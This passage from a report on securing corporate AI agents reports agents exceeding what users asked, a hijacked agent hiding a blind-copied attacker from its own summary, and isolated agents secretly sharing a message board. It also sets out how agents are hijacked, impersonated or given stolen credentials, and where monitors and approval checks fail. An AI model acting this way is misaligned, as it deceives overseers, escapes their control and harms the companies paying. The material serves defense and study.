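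BluePhishing makes the company directory a less reliable way for colleagues to check an agent. An attacker could name a new agent "Purchasing Agent" and list the real manager as its sponsor. This impersonated agent would have a genuine directory entry and tokens issued by Entra. To write from a company mailbox, it would also need an agent user and a license, and Proofpoint's experiment, as reported, included neither. Still, a directory entry proves only that someone approved the blueprint at some point. As with ordinary consent phishing, companies can reduce the risk by limiting who may approve blueprints from outside the company.

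### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle IT requests, had a different flaw that let an attacker give orders to a company's genuine agents in an employee's name. The security company AppOmni reported it to ServiceNow in October 2025 and called it BodySnatcher.

ServiceNow's chatbot can receive messages from outside programs such as Slack. For each connection, ServiceNow keeps a record, called a provider, that contains a secret for the outside program and a rule for matching its users to ServiceNow accounts. When ServiceNow added providers for outside AI agents, it used the same secret at every customer and matched users by email address alone. Anyone who knew the secret could therefore send messages as any employee whose address they knew, without a password or a second factor.

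AppOmni considered this impersonation a fairly small risk by itself. An attacker could have asked the IT staff for a favor in an administrator's name, but would not have received their answers. The agents made the risk much worse because a message could also start any active agent the impersonated employee was allowed to use, even one the company had never made available in a chat channel. ServiceNow shipped a sample agent that could create records in any part of the system. In AppOmni's test, an outsider posed as an administrator and had this agent create an account with full administrative rights.

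The case is closest to a compromised principal, since nothing the agent read had hijacked it and the attacker had no copy of its credentials. But the attacker never signed in to the administrator's account, so a defender who checked that account for unfamiliar logins would probably have found none.

ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on October 30, 2025, a week after AppOmni's report, and later removed the sample agent. It published its advisory in January 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that there was no evidence that attackers had exploited it. AppOmni advises companies to require a second factor when linking accounts, review agents before approving them, and remove unused ones.

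ServiceNow's shared secret concentrated risk even more than Microsoft's blueprint credentials do. The secret was the same for every customer with the affected providers, and it never changed. A blueprint credential covers only the agents of one blueprint, and a careful publisher can keep it private and replace it. ServiceNow could fix the flaw and still manage agents centrally, because its design didn't require a shared secret. In Entra, the concentration of risk is part of the design, because a blueprint has to be able to authenticate all its agents.

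### Agents that never get an account

These controls apply only to agents that a company has registered. Petri's *The Agents Entra Can’t See* argues that the biggest risk comes from agents that work through employees' own accounts and trusted devices. Microsoft now requires an administrator to approve the most dangerous permissions, but employees can still approve some limited ones. One of these, "offline_access", gives an agent a refresh token, which lets it keep its access in the background.

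Such an agent has no sponsor and no directory entry of its own. If it writes from a purchasing manager's mailbox, a clerk who looks up the sender will find only the manager's entry.

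## Monitoring agents for signs of compromise

A company can record much more about an agent's work than about an employee's. It has no log of which email led a manager to write to accounts payable, but for a purchasing agent it can store the task a manager assigned, every document the agent read before sending a message, and the exact contents of every tool call (a request to other software, such as a mail server).

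Ordinary security logs show only some signs of compromise. Park points out in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* that a hijacked agent uses its own credentials and approved tools, so the audit log shows routine operations.

*ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a fuller record that Uber keeps of its employees' coding agents. Once an hour, a program on each computer collects the users' prompts, the agents' written reasoning, the tool calls with their results, and a list of installed tools. If a user asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent then reads the computer's login keys and contacts an outside website, the record shows that these actions had nothing to do with the request. A company could instead collect tool calls at a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. This is easier to set up, but a gateway doesn't normally receive the prompt that started the work.

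These records are sensitive in themselves. Uber removes secrets from them where it can, lets only security staff read them, and keeps them for 13 months.

### Comparison with past behavior

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, tested a behavioral baseline on an agent much like the one in the purchasing example, an assistant that files procurement requests for a car manufacturer. The method has four steps:

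1. The system collects the tool calls from normal runs at a gateway.
2. It works out which tools normally follow which, and splits long runs into short units.
3. A language model summarizes the conditions under which each unit normally occurs, such as the type of purchase that leads to a particular form.
4. For a new run, the system checks whether each unit has occurred before and whether its usual conditions hold.

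The researchers generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for this agent. With the best of five language models, the system caught 93.3% of the abnormal runs. The published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 6% of the normal ones. With the weakest model, it caught 71.3% of the abnormal runs and flagged about 22% of the normal ones. Even a 6% false alarm rate would be a burden when an agent handles hundreds of tasks a day, because attacks are rare and nearly all the alerts would be false.

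Liu and colleagues also tried the system at a technology company, on a production agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The system caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that the company's testers had planted. The exercise did not measure false alarms in everyday work, and the researchers do not report running costs or a test against attackers who had studied the baseline.

Whether monitoring would detect the fraud in the $48,000 invoice depends on the agent's habits. If the agent always looks up the supplier's record and writes to the supplier's known address before it forwards new bank details, a run without those steps would look unusual. If it usually just passes the message on, the fraudulent run would have the same sequence of steps as a genuine one, and the account number would be new in both.

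A stolen credential should be easier to find by comparing the mail server's messages with the agent's records. The thief's software can send the email without reading any invoices first, so the server would have a message that matches no run in those records.

### Why baselines are harder for agents

An employee's habits change slowly, while an agent may get a different kind of task every hour. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this difference matters, using a system that learns from earlier runs the order of actions and the sources of the values in them, such as the user's prompt or an outside email. The system then checks sensitive values against a list of those seen before and sends the few remaining doubtful cases to a language model.

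On 5,380 recorded runs, the system blocked 96.8% of successful attacks and wrongly stopped 3.6% of normal runs. It added an average of only 0.07 seconds per run, because the language model judged only 3.1% of actions. On tasks from two older benchmarks that it wasn't trained on, the system still blocked 90.9% of attacks, but it also stopped more than a third of normal runs. One reason was that these tasks required the agent to find details such as account numbers in outside files, which purchasing agents do routinely.

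Older intrusion detectors, which monitor the computer rather than the agent's tool calls, do worse. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested several against attacks on an agent's stored state. One called STIDE flagged all 55 attacks but also 58 of 60 ordinary runs. A narrower detector with a separate baseline for each profile flagged seven ordinary runs, but it could evaluate only 23 of the attacks and caught 20 of them.

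A model update can also change an agent's behavior overnight, even if its tasks and permissions stay the same. The company can reduce the resulting false alarms by running the new version on old tasks and rebuilding the baseline before release. Detectors that use language models have the same problem. Li and colleagues keep their detector on a fixed model version and rerun two benchmarks before changing that version.

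Comparing an agent with its peers doesn't solve this, because every copy may receive the update on the same day. Copies can also influence one another. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had shared an unsanctioned message board. A detector that flagged only agents that differed from their peers could have classified their shared behavior as normal.

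### Checking each action against the task

A second method checks whether an action belongs to the agent's current job, without considering the agent's history. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a system that splits the user's request into steps and matches each step to a kind of operation, such as reading a file or sending a message. The system adds the supporting operations each step needs and any limits the user stated, then compares every tool call with these operations and limits. The agent may fill in missing details as it works, but these can't extend its authority.

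The best live data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a separate classifier checks riskier actions before they happen. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the documents the agent has read, which might contain injected instructions. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reviews what the first blocked.

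On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated a vague instruction as permission. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history.

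Those 52 cases involved an overeager agent, not an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of these attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and others that Apollo had held back.

In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the safeguards on. But even without the safeguards, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so this result is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness. The attackers had also optimized their attempts against an older Claude model, not against the safeguards.

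*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to judge actions by the task instead of looking for suspicious text. The researchers tested seven existing defenses, most of which try to recognize injected instructions, on a small model. The most effective fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their text after seeing the results succeeded 41.8% of the time. Part of the increase may come from case selection, since the researchers ran the adaptive attacks only on 40 cases picked as vulnerable. They then trained two small models to check each step against the user's task, and adaptive attacks on these models succeeded about 3% to 4% of the time.

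A task check can also be too strict. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) cites an earlier system, Task Shield, that let through only 2.07% of attacks but blocked about 30% of legitimate requests.

Uber's detector combines a task check with company policies, known attack methods and the source code of the tools. On a benchmark of 302 tasks, it caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. It cost $0.024 and took 18.5 seconds per task. In live use, the system covers more than 7,200 computers and 10,000 agent sessions a day, but 49% of the alerts that reached human analysts were false. Another 17% were real but harmless, mostly from Uber's own security testers. The remaining 34% were true, and most often concerned exposed passwords and keys rather than hijacked agents.

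These results are compatible. A detector that raised no false alarms in 260 tasks could still have a true false-alarm rate of 1%, which would mean about 100 a day at Uber's volume. Li and colleagues add that real work includes long, complicated sessions that look suspicious, such as analyzing a large codebase.

OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents. IT Brief Australia reports that in five months the system reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. The system flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't reveal cases that both the monitor and the employees missed.

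A task check would probably let the bank-details email through if the manager's instruction was "handle orders and supplier correspondence", because a supplier's change of bank details falls under supplier correspondence. The check would be more likely to catch the email if the task was to find out whether one order had shipped. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that an action can be relevant to a task without being authorized, and that a document can supply facts without giving permission. The check should therefore test whether the manager allowed the agent to request changes to payment details. But an attacker who controls the manager's account can write a task that matches the fraudulent request.

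### Tracking the influence of untrusted text

The third method traces information from its source to the agent's action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that a document's safety depends on how the agent uses it as well as on its content. For example, a web page may be safe to summarize but unsafe if an instruction in it determines who receives an email.

The system labels each source as trusted or untrusted and passes the label on to anything the agent derives from it. Before a sensitive action, it checks the labels on the values the action uses. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) gives a small example in which a program fetches text from an outside site, takes on that site's label, and gets an error when it tries to write to a destination that requires trusted data.

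For the bank-details request, this method gives accounts payable the most useful information of the four. The supplier's email is labeled untrusted, and the account number keeps that label when the agent copies it into a message. The system can then hold the message or add a note that the number came from an outside email. The note isn't evidence of fraud, because a genuine change of bank would carry the same label. But the clerk can see from it that the manager didn't supply the number and that someone should call the supplier. If an attacker types the number into an order from the manager's account, however, the system will label it as trusted.

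The main difficulty is that a language model mixes everything it reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system whose basic version gives the model's response the labels of all the messages the model received. This is safe but often too cautious, because an email that had no effect on the response still passes on its label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", where every piece of data has every label and the labels are useless. A purchasing agent that reads supplier mail could reach that point within a morning. Companies can define exceptions, for example by letting the agent use an order number from an outside email to look up that order.

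Stricter systems block more legitimate work and take longer to run. Sequeira and colleagues tested CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before it reads untrusted data and tracks which data influence each action. It blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of normal runs, and a run took 26.6 seconds, compared with about four to five for their own system. Rassul and Rashid cite a much smaller loss for CaMeL, with completed tasks falling from 84% to 77%. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap, because Sequeira and colleagues included open-ended tasks that are hard to plan in advance.

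Another approach, MELON, runs the agent a second time with key data hidden and checks whether it behaves differently. According to Rassul and Rashid, this doubles the computation and has a false alarm rate of 9.28%. He et al. include MELON among defenses that did well against fixed attacks but let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

Agent-Sentry also tracks the source of each value. It blocked 91% to 92% of attacks across three different wordings. But according to the paper, its final check won't reliably stop a fake invoice that matches a real one except for the attacker's account number, which is almost identical to the purchasing example. The system also relies on the agent to report where each value came from, though it checks some of these reports against the original text.

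All of these figures come from benchmarks. There appear to be no published results for this method on live company email.

### Fixed rules and new recipients

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules without interpreting anything. For example, a rule could require a person to approve any message to an address the agent has never written to before. This would have stopped the Varonis test agent from emailing keys to a stranger's Gmail account.

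It wouldn't stop the request about the $48,000 invoice, because accounts payable is one of the purchasing agent's regular recipients. A better rule for that case would hold any message whose account number differs from the one on file for the supplier. The rule would delay genuine changes too, but suppliers rarely change banks. It would also work if the order came from the manager's hijacked account, because it doesn't depend on who gave the order. The company would have to apply it at the mail server, or a thief with a stolen credential could bypass it.

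*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system with a less absolute recipient rule, which sorts recipients into trusted, untrusted and unknown. Before sensitive data go to an unknown recipient, a language model compares the message with its source records to catch paraphrased as well as copied data.

Rassul and Rashid tested fixed rules in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Their system allowed transfers only to known accounts and email only to approved domains. It also gave the agent fake tools and fake passwords that no legitimate task required, so any use of them was a sign of compromise. On two commercial models, the system caught 90.7% and 100% of the attacks that the agent had obeyed. It raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, added less than 50 milliseconds per tool call, and needed no extra calls to a language model.

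The researchers then ran 1,728 tests with attacks designed to evade the system, some of which assumed that the attacker knew all of its rules. All 43 attacks that succeeded against a commercial model triggered an alarm. On two open models, seven of 41 successful attacks escaped detection. In some of these, the agent put spaces in an account number, so an exact comparison found no match. In the others, it put stolen credentials in a field that the rules didn't cover. Both gaps are easy to close, but a company may not find similar gaps in its own rules until an attacker exploits them.

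The lack of false alarms depends on a complete list of approved values. Sequeira and colleagues tested Progent, a system of written rules, on their larger set of tasks. It blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of normal runs. One address was a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others, and a list can't distinguish between those uses.

Lists of forbidden actions are weaker still. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands, in which 69.0% to 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the technique. It also cites a study in which a strict policy enforced before each tool call cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero. For email, a company should therefore list allowed recipients rather than forbidden ones.

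Uber has live results for one fixed rule, which scans each prompt for passwords and keys before it reaches a coding agent. Of 212 different strings the rule flagged across hundreds of thousands of sessions, 206 were real credentials. The number it missed is unknown. There appear to be no comparable figures for recipient rules on live email.

| Method and study | Attacks caught in benchmarks | Normal runs flagged or stopped | Live company results |
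|---|---|---|---|
| Past behavior, Liu and colleagues | 93.3% | About 6% | 132 of 140 planted anomalies caught |
| Task check, Anthropic | 94.3% of synthetic data thefts | Not measured on a benchmark | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked, 17% of overeager ones missed |
| Task and policy check, Li and colleagues | 67% | 0 of 260 | 49% of alerts false |
| Untrusted text, CaMeL as tested by Sequeira and colleagues | 99.3% | 69% | None |
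| Fixed rules, Rassul and Rashid | 90.7% and 100% of attacks the agent obeyed | 0 of 485 | None |

All the live results come from coding agents. An email agent reads far more text from strangers, so its error rates could be quite different.

Companies can combine methods. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how Gusto, a payroll company, sends its agents' tool calls through a proxy with fixed limits before the task check evaluates them.

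### What Entra's logs reveal

Many companies will start with the logs they already have. According to Datadog, agsign-ins in Microsoft's Entra have the same format as those of ordinary applications, so existing monitoring tools can read them. One field shows whether a blueprint signed in, and another shows what kind of credential it used. If a blueprint that normally uses a certificate signs in with a secret, someone should find out why.

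The clearest warning sign appears earlier, when an attacker adds a credential to one of the company's own blueprints. Entra's audit log records this as "Update application – Certificates and secrets management". Credential changes to ordinary applications produce the same entry, so the company has to check each entry against its planned changes. Vendors have to do this for their own blueprints.

Microsoft has announced automatic detection of risky agents, but in July 2026 its documentation said that all of these detections were offline.

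Entra's logs are therefore most useful for detecting stolen credentials. They are little help in detecting a hijacked agent, because it signs in as usual. If the principal is compromised, the manager's sign-ins matter more than the agent's.

### After an alert

The first decision is whether to stop the agent. Anthropic's system initially refuses only the flagged action and lets Claude look for a safer way to do the job, so one false alarm doesn't end the run. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user to take over, or ends the run if no user is present. An email agent needs a lower threshold for stopping when a payment request looks suspicious, because it can't take back a message that someone has read.

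An administrator can disable an agent identity or a whole blueprint in the Entra admin center, but deleting either requires Microsoft Graph, a programming interface. Disabling is the better first step because it is quicker and investigators may still need to examine the agent's settings.

Suspension doesn't necessarily cancel tokens the agent already has, so the response team should also revoke refresh tokens and end open sessions wherever the service allows it. The next step depends on the type of compromise:

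- If an attacker has stolen or added a credential, the company has to remove it and check every other agent that shares the blueprint.
- If the agent is hijacked, new credentials won't help. The malicious text may still be in its inbox or memory, and the agent could read it again after a restart.
- If the principal's account is compromised, the company has to secure that account before it restarts the agent, or the attacker can simply repeat the order.

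The team then has to review the mail the agent sent. The mail server's log is a better source than the Sent Items folder, since an agent can send a message without saving a copy there. The review should go back to when the agent first read the suspicious text or when the unauthorized credential appeared, which may be long before the alert. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a tool that examines an agent's records after the fact and traces the influence of untrusted text through paraphrases, decisions and memories that persist between sessions. In 400 test scenarios, it traced this influence substantially better than FIDES. An investigator could use such a tool to find other messages that the same malicious email had influenced.

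Recipients need to hear about suspicious messages quickly and through a channel the attacker doesn't control, starting with anyone who received a payment request. At Uber, credentials had often left the company by the time an alert appeared, and staff soon had more alerts than they could review by hand, so the company began to block credentials automatically. Payment fraud can leave more time to respond. If the $48,000 payment is due on Friday, an alert on Wednesday is early enough, as long as someone calls accounts payable.

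## Approving the transaction instead of trusting the sender

A company can stop a fraudulent payment by checking it against a record that the requesting agent can't change. It can apply the same check to everyone who requests a payment, without working out whether an attacker controls the agent.

Under European payment rules from 2018, the code that approves a remote payment works only for one amount and one payee. The payer sees both before approving, and changing either one invalidates the code, so a criminal who intercepts it can't use it for a different transfer. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) takes these rules as a model for AI agents.

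### The Authority Protocol

*Provable Authority*, dated September 1, 2026, describes a protocol from ChainIT, a company with its own identity and payment products. The protocol treats a payment in the same way whether a person, a group or an agent proposes it:

1. The company keeps an authority record, which lists who may approve what, up to which limits and until when. In the paper's example, a finance director called Jane may approve supplier payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver above $25,000. She has authorized an agent to pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month.
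2. When someone proposes a payment, the system writes out the payer, payee, destination account, amount and other details in a fixed format and computes a hash of them, called a digest. Changing any of these details produces a different digest.
3. The system checks whether the authority record still permits the payment and whether the supporting evidence is recent enough. Each fact, such as a supplier's identity or the result of a sanctions check, has its own source and expiry date. For a new payee or a changed account, the system has to check the current status instead of relying on a stored result.
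4. The system reserves the amount against the relevant limit. If the agent proposes two $4,000 payments at once with $5,000 left for the month, only one gets a reservation. Without this step, both could read the same balance and go through.
5. If the payment is outside the agent's limits, a person with independent authority reviews the details and approves that exact digest.
6. The system repeats its checks and issues a credential that authorizes this one payment, works once and expires within minutes.
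7. The software that connects to the bank recomputes the digest from the actual bank instruction. If it matches, the software uses up the credential and submits the payment.

The agent can propose payments but never holds the bank credentials. Jane's approval of a larger payment doesn't raise the agent's limits for the next one.

A single-use credential does not by itself prevent double payment, because an agent that gets no reply may ask for another credential. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes a system that ties all retries to a lasting record of the user's single decision. ChainIT's protocol requires the connecting software to find out what happened to a payment before it submits another.

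*Provable Authority* describes a design but gives no formal proof or test results to show that it works. The design also depends on how the company connects to its bank. Banks don't generally accept ChainIT's credentials, so the connecting software has to check them. An employee who could sign in to the bank's website and pay from there would bypass every step.

### Signed mandates and recorded proposals

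Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed mainly for shopping. According to PPC Land, Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance and released version 0.2 on April 28, 2026. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is based on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may do. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that a checkout mandate covers what the user wants to buy, and a payment mandate covers how they want to pay.

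A user who is present signs "closed" mandates for one finalized purchase. If the user will be away, they sign "open" mandates with limits, such as a budget, and the agent later signs the closed ones. The merchant and the payment companies then check that the purchase falls within the limits. The consent screen must run on ordinary software, not a language model, so that a hijacked agent can't rewrite what the user sees.

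AP2 takes its authority from the user's signature, while the Authority Protocol takes it from a company record that also governs human employees. The company record suits accounts payable better, because a purchasing manager's signature alone may not be enough to approve a $48,000 payment. The two also handle budgets differently. Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2's sample software and found that it enforces a total budget only if the developer keeps a running count. Otherwise, two payments that are each under the budget can both pass, even if their total exceeds it. AP2's signed mandates withstood all the researchers' attempts to alter the amount or the payee.

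A valid mandate doesn't show why the agent chose a seller. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) examines AP2's original version, in which the agent ranks offers that contain free text written by merchants. A merchant could use that text to give the agent instructions, and every later signature would still be valid. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), AP2's records can show what each party saw but don't help a user whose agent has bought something the user didn't approve.

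Signed terms also have no effect if the payment system doesn't check them. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that pay with stablecoins, digital currencies tied to ordinary money. A mandate can name the merchant, the order and the company that should submit the payment, but the currency's software enforces only the fields that the user's wallet signs. Of 26,653 sampled payment authorizations for one stablecoin, USD Coin, 98.7% used a method that let anyone holding the signature submit the payment. This doesn't mean that anyone misused them. The researchers also built a stricter version, which rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests.

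In the Internet-Draft *Agent Operation Authorization*, Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026) propose a more general method, an extension of OAuth that could cover email as well as payments. The agent turns the user's request into a formal rule and sends it to the authorization server, which shows the user a plain-language description. If the user agrees, the server issues a token containing a signed record of the text it displayed, the user's response and the time.

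In the draft's example, a user asks for "something cheap", and the agent interprets this as items under $50. The record would help settle a later dispute over whether the user agreed to that figure. But the sample rule checks only the amount, while the text the user sees also mentions a shopping cart and a promotion. A hijacked agent could exploit such a gap. The March 2026 version of the draft was valid until September 17.

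### Approval through a separate channel

An approval is useful only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce it. Kodathala and colleagues cite an experiment, *Agents of Chaos*, in which two agents rightly distrusted an email. The agents then asked the owner's Discord account to confirm its own identity, even though the attacker might have controlled that account too. The town of Surfside Beach made the same mistake when it checked new bank details by email.

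The approver also has to see the real action instead of the agent's description of it. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent attempts a risky action, the gateway stores the exact tool call and displays it on the user's phone. If the user approves, the phone signs a hash of the call with a passkey, a private key that the user unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The gateway then carries out only the stored call.

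In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to a boss. The compromised agent blind-copied an attacker and left this out of its description of the request. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved the request when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the gateway's display. Across the other attacks, the models caught fewer than a third from the agent's descriptions and nearly all from the gateway's display. They also refused some harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

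The researchers used a proof tool, Tamarin, to show that the gateway carries out an action only after the user has approved it. The proof rests on three assumptions: that the user decides from the displayed details rather than the agent's explanation, that an attacker can't register a phone as the user's before the user does, and that the approval page shows the same action it asks the phone to sign. When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. A company that adopts such a system therefore has to protect phone registration as carefully as the approvals.

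A phone did no better in the tests than a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own computer. But the researchers did not simulate an attacker who controlled that computer's display, and that threat is the main reason to use a separate device. No people took part, so the tests can't show how often a busy employee would notice a wrong account number.

Many existing approval prompts are weaker. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software frameworks for running agents. In four of the eight where they could measure it, someone could change the action after the user had approved it.

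Recipients also need to know whether a person has approved a particular request. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a signature with two markers, one showing that the agent is acting within its mandate and another showing that a person approved this specific action. A supplier could accept the first for a routine order but require the second for a new delivery address.

### From the bank-details request to the payment

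Suppose the company keeps a register of suppliers' bank accounts. Under the company's authority record, the purchasing agent can propose changes to the register but cannot make them, and two finance employees must approve each change. The purchasing manager is not an approver.

Accounts payable receives the agent's email about the supplier's new account. The clerk enters a proposal with the supplier's name and the old and new account numbers. Because the account is new, the system requires fresh evidence, so the clerk calls the supplier on the phone number already on file. If the supplier says it hasn't changed banks, the clerk rejects the proposal and reports the agent.

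If the supplier confirms the change, the clerk records who confirmed it and when. On their phones, the two approvers see both account numbers and the record of the call, and each signs that exact change. The system then updates the register.

On Friday, the company pays the invoice. The system compares the destination with the register, reserves $48,000 and asks two people to approve the payment. If someone changes the account number after the first approval, the digest changes, so that approval no longer counts. *Provable Authority* describes this case with a $60,000 wire and notes that the protection works the same way without an agent.

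| Explanation | What happens to the request | How a false request could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine request | The supplier confirms it, and the company pays after a short delay | Not applicable |
| Impersonated agent | The supplier denies the change | The clerk calls a number from the email |
| Stolen credential | The thief can propose the change but not approve it, and the supplier denies it | The thief also gets access to the register |
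| Hijacked agent | The agent can propose the change but not approve it, and the supplier denies it | The approvers rely on the agent's explanation and skip the call |
| Compromised principal | The manager's account can't approve the change, and the supplier denies it | The attacker also controls the approvers' accounts and phones |

All four kinds of fraud fail when the clerk calls the supplier, so the protection depends on the clerk actually making the call. If the clerk records a call that never took place, two careful approvers may sign the criminal's account number, and their signatures will be valid. *Provable Authority* lists deceived approvers and collusion among the risks the protocol does not eliminate.

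The scheme also fails if someone corrupts the records it relies on. Once a false account number is in the register, a payment to that account matches the register and passes every later check. Cabarrus County lost its money this way when staff changed the contractor's details and made the payment weeks later.

An attacker might change the authority record instead, for instance to let the purchasing agent edit bank details or to name a new approver. Checking that the record is current doesn't help, because the attacker's version is the current one. ChainIT's protocol keeps the earlier versions, but an investigator might not read them until after the money is sent. A company should check changes to either record at least as strictly as it checks payments, and the people who can edit the authority record shouldn't be able to approve payments.

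Like callbacks, transaction approval works less well for requests for information. An approver can check the file and every recipient, but still has to judge whether those recipients should have the file.

### Approval fatigue

The main objection to approvals is that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 97% of its permission prompts. This figure is weak evidence by itself, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

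Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, they got a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Two approvers who each independently caught 13.6% of bad requests would together catch only about 25%.

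The testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own work, since they were in an artificial environment. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. No comparable measurements appear to exist for finance employees approving payments that agents propose.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information to decide sensibly, for example because it showed a command without its effects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust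 in the agent.

Attackers can exploit an approver's fatigue by sending many requests. Kodathala and colleagues limited the number of requests an agent could send and blocked the agent after three refusals, but these attacks still succeeded about half the time against a simulated human approver.

Approvals also cause delay. The gateway's processing took only a few milliseconds, but an approver in a meeting might take hours to respond. If people have to approve everything, the company loses much of the benefit of having an agent. *Provable Authority* concedes that confirming every transaction "would make the delegation meaningless".

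The usual response is to ask people to approve only risky actions. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's advice to payment companies, recommends pausing for unusual merchants, unusual amounts and new payment methods. This should help because people seem to read some requests more carefully than others. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though some of those rejections were probably about quality rather than safety.

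A threshold based only on the amount would miss the bank-details request, which doesn't move any money. An attacker could also split a large payment into several small ones. The organization should therefore require approval for certain kinds of action, such as adding a payee or changing an account, and for payments that take the total for a period above a limit. This would still interrupt finance employees much less often than asking them to approve every invoice.

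Software can also do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and the testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems in use. For a payment, comparing the account number with the one in the register is more reliable than either software or human review, provided the register is correct. People can then concentrate on reviewing the few changes to the register.

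### The company and its bank

If the $48,000 goes to a criminal, the company will probably bear the loss unless someone recovers the money. In the US, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers wire transfers and commercial payment orders (instructions to a bank to pay someone). According to Goodwin, every state has adopted Article 4A in nearly identical form.

Virginia's version, in the Code of Virginia's *Issue and Acceptance of Payment Order*, binds customers to a payment order if they authorized it or are responsible for it under the law of agency. In the purchasing example, the company has authorized the payment because the clerk who sent the order had the authority to pay invoices, even though the clerk was deceived about the account. Materials from the University at Buffalo School of Law cite a 2024 decision, *Jajati v. JPMorgan Chase Bank*, for the rule that a bank owes no refund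 if the order was authorized or "effective".

An unauthorized order is effective if the bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank followed it in good faith. This rule would matter if a hijacked agent, or a thief with its credential, sent the order straight to the bank. To decide whether the procedure was reasonable, a judge would consider the customer's wishes, its usual payments, the alternatives the bank had offered, and the practice of similar banks and customers.

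If a customer refuses a bank's reasonable security procedure and agrees in writing to be bound by a weaker one, the law treats the weaker one as reasonable. A company that turns down its bank's confirmation calls so that its agent can pay faster might therefore bear the loss if the agent is hijacked.

Under the Virginia text, a bank could not rely on the agent's usual address alone, because requiring orders to come from a known email address, network address or phone number is not by itself a security procedure. The customer can also avoid paying for an unauthorized order by proving that it came neither from anyone entrusted with the customer's payments nor from anyone who got in through the customer's systems or used information from a source the customer controlled. This would be hard to prove if the agent was hijacked inside the company. If thieves took the credential from the agent's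 vendor, as they did with Drift, the parties might dispute whether the customer controlled that source.

Putting the supplier's name on the payment gives little protection, because the receiving bank may pay by the account number if it doesn't know that the name and number identify different people.

### The company and outsiders

The law of agency offers several ways to hold a company responsible when an outsider relies on its agent, for instance when a supplier ships goods that a hijacked purchasing agent ordered. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that a user might give an AI agent implied authority by repeatedly letting it perform a kind of task without intervening. Under ratification, a company that knowingly keeps the benefits of an unauthorized order may be bound as if it had approved the order.

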